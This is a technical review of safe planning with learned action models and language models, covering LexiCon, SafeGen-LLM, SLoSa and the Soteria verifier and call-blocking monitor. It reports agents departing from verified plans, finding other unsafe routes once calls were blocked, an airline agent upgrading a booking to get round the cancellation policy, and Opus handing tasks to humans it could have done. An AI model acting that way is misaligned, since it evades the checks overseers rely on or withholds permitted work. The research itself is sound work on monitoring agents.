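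### Learning a cautious model

A program can learn a model from recorded runs instead of repairing a handwritten one. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) warns that a model can agree with the records and still produce plans that fail. For example, a model with correct effects but no preconditions agrees with every successful run.

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, solve this by having the program treat a condition as necessary for an action, roughly speaking, unless a recorded run shows that the action works without it. If the robot has only lifted a sealed flask in S, the learned model allows lifting only in S and only when the flask is sealed. Plans made with this model are guaranteed to work in reality, though the planner may miss others that would also have worked. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with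 Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the guarantee to actions whose effects depend on the state.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) adds an optimistic model, which keeps every plan that might work. A modeller can use the pessimistic model to choose a plan to execute, but not to prove that no unsafe plan exists, because it may leave out an unsafe plan that is possible in reality. That proof requires the optimistic model, and it holds only if the model predicts the effects of actions correctly.

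"Safe" in this work means that a plan runs and has the predicted effects. If the staff have always carried flasks through C, the learned model will allow that too. These methods also use only the facts they are given. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tell the language model not to introduce new facts, and Sheng and Bercher's repairs only add or remove existing facts in action descriptions. The record of a delivery through Y contains only the positions of the robot and the flask, so no program can learn from it that people were standing in the room.

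## Language models that plan under trajectory constraints

The planners described so far all need someone to write the facts, actions and constraints in a formal language. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how text continues, can take a rule in plain English and write a plan directly. But nothing in this process ensures that the plan satisfies the rule.

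Researchers therefore began to put formal checks around language models. In 2024, Yang, Raman and co-authors presented the "Safety Chip". According to *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), it enforces LTL constraints on a robot agent controlled by a language model. Later work has measured how well language models obey such constraints unaided, and has tried to improve their compliance through training and formal proofs.

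### Constraints stated in English

LexiCon (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) is a program that generates constrained planning problems, describes them in English and checks a language model's answers. Its five domains are Blocksworld, Logistics, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, BabyAI (an agent moving between rooms with locked doors) and AlfWorld (household tasks).

A constraint chosen at random often makes no difference to the plan or makes the problem unsolvable. LexiCon therefore starts by having a classical planner, SymK, find a shortest plan without constraints, and then looks for constraints that this plan violates. For an `always` constraint, it samples facts and negated facts and discards the unsuitable ones. In the flask problem, SymK would return the short plan, and the selection would work like this:

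| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `(always (sealed))` | Discard | The flask starts open, so no plan can satisfy this |
| `(always (not (at X)))` | Discard | The short plan already satisfies this |
| `(always (not (at C)))` | Keep | This is true at the start but false in the short plan's third state |

LexiCon also discards any constraint that contradicts or repeats an earlier one. It then compiles the constraints away with LiftedTCORE and solves the resulting problem with SymK to find the length of the shortest valid plan. In one BabyAI problem, three constraints raise that length from 4 actions to 14.

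Templates translate the formulas into English. For example, `always` becomes "The following expression must hold in every state", followed by a description of the fact. The language model has to find a shortest valid plan, and a checker runs its answer on the compiled problem. LiftedTCORE turns many constraints into preconditions, so the checker returns "invalid" whether a plan breaks a constraint or includes an impossible action. LexiCon's scores therefore don't show how many of the failed plans were unsafe.

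Mantenoglou and colleagues tested five models that reason step by step before answering: GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each domain had 30 problems for each number of constraints. OpenAI's o3 did as follows in Blocksworld:

| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with a shortest plan | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

With ten constraints, most of the models found no valid plan of any length for most problems. Four models without step-by-step reasoning did much worse. With one constraint, none of them produced valid plans for more than 26% of the problems in any domain, and none found a shortest plan for any problem with more than one constraint.

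The decline may be due to longer plans rather than the constraints themselves, because adding constraints also makes the shortest plan longer and the models make more mistakes in long plans. In the BabyAI problem with 14 actions, o3's plan failed because it included picking up a box the agent wasn't facing, and Claude's failed because it included putting one down in front of a door. R1's was the only plan that failed because it violated a constraint. A comparison with unconstrained problems whose shortest plans are equally long would help separate the two effects.

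LexiCon is also lenient about format. If a model writes an action incorrectly, the checker replaces it with the most similar valid action. It did this for 96% of Claude's plans for Sokoban problems with ten constraints. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but a safety check has to examine the plan that the robot will carry out.

The language models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. However, LexiCon generated and solved a problem in about a tenth of the time the language models took to attempt it. For someone who already has a PDDL model, the classical planner was clearly the better choice.

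### Training on a validator's verdicts

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to obey PDDL3 constraints in four domains: Blocksworld, Ferry (transporting cars), Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) and Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts). One Spanner problem requires the worker to tighten one nut before another and to enter the tool shed at most once. The classical planner OPTIC solved the problems, and the plan validator VAL confirmed the solutions.

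Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the validated plans, using 500 problems per domain. The second stage uses a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight plans for each problem, and a program scores them using VAL's output. For each plan, training uses the difference between its reward and the group's average:

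Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K)/K,

where rᵢ is the reward of plan i and K is the number of plans in the group. Training makes plans with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely.

The rewards depend on five classes of outcome. The table applies them to a group of four plans for the flask problem with the room-C rule:

| Outcome | Reward | Example | Its reward | Difference from average |
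|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format error | −1 | None in this group | – | – |
| Safety violation | −0.9 to −0.6 | Short plan | −0.78 | −0.615 |
| Precondition violation | −0.6 to −0.3 | Move to X, pick | −0.48 | −0.315 |
| Goal not reached | −0.4 to −0.1 | Pick, move to X, drop | −0.40 | −0.235 |
| Success | 1 | Detour | 1.00 | +1.165 |

A plan that violates a safety constraint or a precondition gets a higher reward the later its first violation occurs. A plan that only misses the goal gets a higher reward for each part of the goal it achieves. Fan and colleagues intended the reward ranges for these failures not to overlap. Plans that violate a safety constraint never score higher than plans with either of the other failures, but the ranges for preconditions and goals do overlap, so a plan with an impossible action near the end can outscore one that only misses the goal.

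They tested the trained models on 50 new problems per domain. These are the averages over the four domains:

| Model and stage | Success | Safety violation | Precondition violation | Goal not reached | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 1.0% | 11.5% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning | 87.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, after GRPO | 95.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
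| Llama-8B, before training | 0% | 4.0% | 40.5% | 0% | 55.5% |
| Llama-8B, after fine-tuning | 72.0% | 6.5% | 18.0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Llama-8B, after GRPO | 85.5% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 0% |

After both stages, one of Qwen's 200 plans and four of Llama's violated a safety constraint. These rates can be misleading, because VAL can only report a safety violation if the plan runs far enough to reach it. Fan and colleagues also trained a third model, Mistral-7B, on Blocksworld alone. Before training, 98% of its plans failed on a precondition and 2% violated a safety constraint. The rate of safety violations rose to 10% after the first stage, then fell to 4% after the second.

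The results also do not cover unseen domains. The test that Fan and colleagues call "cross-domain" uses new problems from the same four domains as the training, so it does not show whether a model trained to move blocks and cars would obey a rule about flasks in a laboratory.

They justify using a language model by pointing to larger problems and more flexible input. OPTIC had already solved the test problems, which involved no more than six blocks, so the trained models couldn't beat it there. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 much harder problems in each of two domains, while OPTIC solved 22 and 31 within 300 seconds and Fast Downward solved 13 and 7. But GPT-5.2 wasn't one of the trained models, and these problems were too hard for them. Planners can also do well on large Blocksworld problems, as TLPlan did with 100 blocks, though it needed a handwritten control formula.

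In a demonstration with a real robot arm, a plan from a classical planner that received no safety constraints broke a stacking rule and caused a collision. The trained language model's plan caused no collision. This result is good evidence for including the constraint, but not for preferring a language model over a planner.

### Models small enough for a robot

A robot may not have a reliable connection to a data centre, and its own computer has limited memory and power. Xu and colleagues, partly the same group, therefore trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), storing each parameter in 4 bits. Their method, SLoSa, works much like SafeGen-LLM but chooses its training problems more carefully. SLoSa keeps a constraint only if the constraint rules out the plan that a classical planner found without it and another valid plan exists.

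To test whether this matters, they trained the smallest model on three kinds of data, without the reinforcement learning stage, and gave it 200 test problems:

| Training data | Plans that reached the goal | Of these, plans that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 35 | 28 |
| Constraints, half of which change the plan | 112 | 6 |
| Only constraints that change the plan | 119 | 1 |

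Training with constraints makes a large difference. The advantage of using only constraints that change the plan is less certain, because the last two rows differ by just five unsafe plans.

SLoSa also reverses part of SafeGen-LLM's ranking by penalizing precondition violations more than safety violations. Xu and colleagues argue that a plan with an impossible action doesn't produce a complete trajectory to check. Within each range, SLoSa uses a classical planner to measure how far the plan was from the goal. In the flask example, the short plan would score about −0.47 and the one with the impossible pick about −0.81.

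They ran the trained models on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices. The success and violation rates come from the 200 test problems:

| Model | Peak memory | Average power | Median time per plan | Success | Safety violation | Precondition violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.89 GB | 17.85 W | 18.28 s | 70.5% | 0.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-8B | 6.06 GB | 23.14 W | 15.88 s | 74.0% | 0% | 18.0% |
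| Qwen3-14B | 11.50 GB | 26.41 W | 22.00 s | 76.0% | 0% | 22.0% |

The models use about as much power as a light bulb, but they are slow. The reinforcement learning stage mainly reduced impossible actions. In the smallest model, it cut precondition violations from 36.5% to 25% and left safety violations at 0.5%.

Xu and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 26.5% of these problems and Claude Sonnet 5 31%, but both had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Most of their failures were precondition violations, which are easy to make without keeping track of the state. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these models perform in normal use. Even with this restriction, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety constraint in just 0.5% of cases, and Claude in none.

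### Proving an agent's plan before it acts

An agent that uses software tools faces uncertainty that classical planning excludes. If a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation, the agent has to look up the reservation to determine whether the rules allow the cancellation. A plan therefore needs different branches depending on what such lookups return.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such agents in which a language model, rather than a classical planner, writes the plan. Dafny, a program that automatically proves properties of code, then tries to verify the plan.

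Soteria needs two kinds of formal statement. A tool contract states what inputs a tool requires and what it guarantees about its output. A policy specification is a formula about the whole sequence of tool calls. One specification requires that before each cancellation, the agent must have checked that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights on that reservation:

for every call c to `Cancel`, there is an earlier call c′ to `No-Flown` for the same reservation, and c′ returned "true".

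This resembles PDDL3's `sometime-before`, but it applies to actions and also compares their inputs and results. Other specifications restrict where data can come from. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier reservation lookup, so the agent can't make it up.

The plan is a graph without cycles. Its nodes are stages, and the connections between them can call tools and have conditions. In an example from He and colleagues, the plan looks up a reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if the booking was made within the last 24 hours. Otherwise, the plan ends without cancelling.

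Let Σ(s) be a formula for everything the plan can assume at stage s, including what the contracts guarantee about earlier calls. Before the agent uses any tool, Dafny tries to prove three things:

- Every call satisfies its contract. If the plan calls tool a under condition g, then Σ(s) and g together must imply a's precondition.
- The plan can't get stuck. Every stage must be reachable, and if the conditions for leaving stage s are g₁, …, gₙ, then Σ(s) must imply that at least one of them is true.
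- Every path to the end of the plan satisfies all the policy specifications. For this proof, Soteria adds a record of all calls, with their order, inputs and results.

The cancellation plan fails the last test because it never calls `No-Flown`. Soteria returns the error to the language model, which can try again up to eight times. If every attempt fails, Soteria uses the plan that came closest to full verification.

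Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria also has a library of verified sub-plans for standard tasks such as cancellations and refunds. In a test on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning attempts with the library produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without it. Each attempt includes any retries.

### Blocking calls during execution

The agent that carries out a verified plan is also a language model and may depart from the plan. Soteria therefore has a monitor that checks each call before the tool runs. It adds the proposed call to the record so far and blocks the call if the extended record would violate a specification. The agent can then consult the remaining steps of the plan to find another way forward. After each call, the monitor checks that the tool's result meets its contract and stops the task if it doesn't.

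The monitors on the Linköping helicopters reported violations only after they had occurred. Soteria can prevent violations because every action passes through its monitor first, but this only works for safety properties. For example, one specification requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Blocking calls can't enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by stopping too early, not by making a particular call. Soteria checks such obligations in the plan and again at the end of the task.

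He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, two for customer service (airline and retail) and one for longer work with files and programs (Toolathlon). They compared it with an agent that only received the rules in English and with three existing protection systems. One of these, NeMo Guardrails, asks a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check formal rules. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest improvements in customer service and for the same two models on Toolathlon:

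| Benchmark | Model | No protection: completed | No protection: completed without violations | Best existing system: completed without violations | Soteria: completed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

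Soteria had no violations in any test. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the same formulas that block calls also define what counts as a violation. The increase in completed retail tasks is more impressive, especially with Opus. Without protection, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human employee instead of making the change.

He and colleagues conclude that making an agent safer need not make it less useful. The Toolathlon results don't fully support this, since Opus completed more tasks without protection when tasks with violations are also counted. A user who doesn't mind whether the agent reads files back might prefer to run it without protection.

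Most of the reported results also come from a single run. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning retries, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without violations and AgentSpec completed 48.0%. That difference is too small to show which is better. Soteria costs more in customer service because it makes a new plan after each customer message. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without protection. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, Soteria was cheaper.

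Another airline test shows what each part of Soteria contributes:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With proofs | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With proofs and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With proofs, sub-plans and monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Proofs alone prevented few violations because the agent could still depart from the plan. The monitor prevented the rest, and it may also have increased the number of completed tasks by directing the agent back to the plan.

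### Low violation rates and rejected plans

Training and verification provide different kinds of assurance. A trained model that makes 100 plans a day and violates constraints in 0.5% of them would produce an unsafe plan every other day, on average. Even zero violations in 200 tests is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. These estimates also assume that the robot's tasks resemble the test problems.

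A verifier checks the plan the robot is about to carry out. A correct verifier rejects every plan that violates the formulas in the model, regardless of how often the language model produces one. Training then matters mainly because it reduces rejections.

Both training projects tested this combination using SafePilot, a system that sends rejected plans back to the language model with an explanation of the error. In Fan and colleagues' test, SafePilot raised the trained Qwen model's success rate from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without training, the same model reached 25% even with SafePilot. In Xu and colleagues' test, the trained Llama model's success rate rose from 74% to 77.5% in at most three rounds. For the remaining 22.5% of problems, the robot would have had no approved plan and should have stayed where it was.

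The verifier checks plans only against the model, so an approved plan can still fail when carried out. Xu and colleagues gave a robot arm 30 Blocksworld tasks and let it carry out only approved plans. The verifier approved plans for 19 tasks, but the arm completed 14 because it placed blocks inaccurately or couldn't reach the top of a stack.

Rejecting unsafe actions can also leave an agent unable to finish its task safely, a problem that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls the "verifier tax". In a study of customer-service agents, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The survey warns that this finding rests on a single study. Soteria tries to solve the problem by giving the agent a plan that shows a safe alternative. The large improvement with Opus suggests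 that this can work, but the repeated test with GPT-5.4-mini showed little benefit over AgentSpec, which blocks calls without providing a plan.

### When the formula doesn't match the rule

A verifier can only enforce the formula it receives, which may not be what the person meant. Suppose the laboratory's rule is "the open flask must never be in room C", and a language model translates it as:

```
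(always (not (and (flask C) (not (sealed)))))
```

This formula has an error that is easy to miss. `(flask C)` is true only when the flask is standing in C, and while the robot is carrying it, `held` is true instead. The short plan satisfies the formula even though the robot carries an open flask past everyone who works there. VAL would approve the plan, and GRPO would give it the full reward for success. The laboratory might be worse off than with no verifier, because people may rely on the approval and stop checking plans themselves.

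Such errors are common. In the benchmark results from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* mentioned earlier, only about a quarter to a third of the planning descriptions written by language models had the right meaning. The survey describes translation as the main obstacle to formal guarantees for language-model agents. However, it gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, because each depends on one or two studies in narrow fields.

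LexiCon avoids the problem by translating in the opposite direction, from formula to English, so the correct formula is known. But its sentences state rules much more precisely than people normally do. Even when the wording is precise, language models can follow English less reliably than PDDL3. When Fan and colleagues used templates to convert their test problems into English, the trained Qwen model's safety violations rose from 0.5% to 4% of plans, or from one plan to eight. They had trained it only on PDDL3, so training on both formats might reduce this difference.

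In Xu and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, a vision-language model wrote the entire PDDL3 problem, including the safety constraints, and the verifier then checked plans against that problem. The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't cover perception errors, and they don't report how often the constraints were translated correctly.

In Soteria, a language model drafts the contracts and specifications, and people check them against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 98 formulas in total, which the agent can reuse for every task in the same field. The review missed some errors, which He and colleagues found while examining the test results. They corrected some formulas and added missing ones, but they don't state how many, so their results don't provide an error rate for translation.

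The published formulas may still contain gaps. In one test without protection, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Yet the published formulas for changing and cancelling reservations would allow it if the agent confirmed that the customer hadn't flown yet and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade. One of their example plans also allows cancellation under travel insurance only for illness or bad weather, while the corresponding formula allows it for any reason.

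As an additional check, a laboratory could use LexiCon's kind of translation to turn each formula back into English for the person who made the rule. The faulty flask formula would read something like "in every state, it is not the case that the flask is standing in C and is open". The word "standing" might reveal the mistake, but the mistake would not show if the template said only "in C". Showing that person a few plans the formula allows would also help. A planner would return the short plan first, and anyone who works in C would immediately see what was wrong with it.
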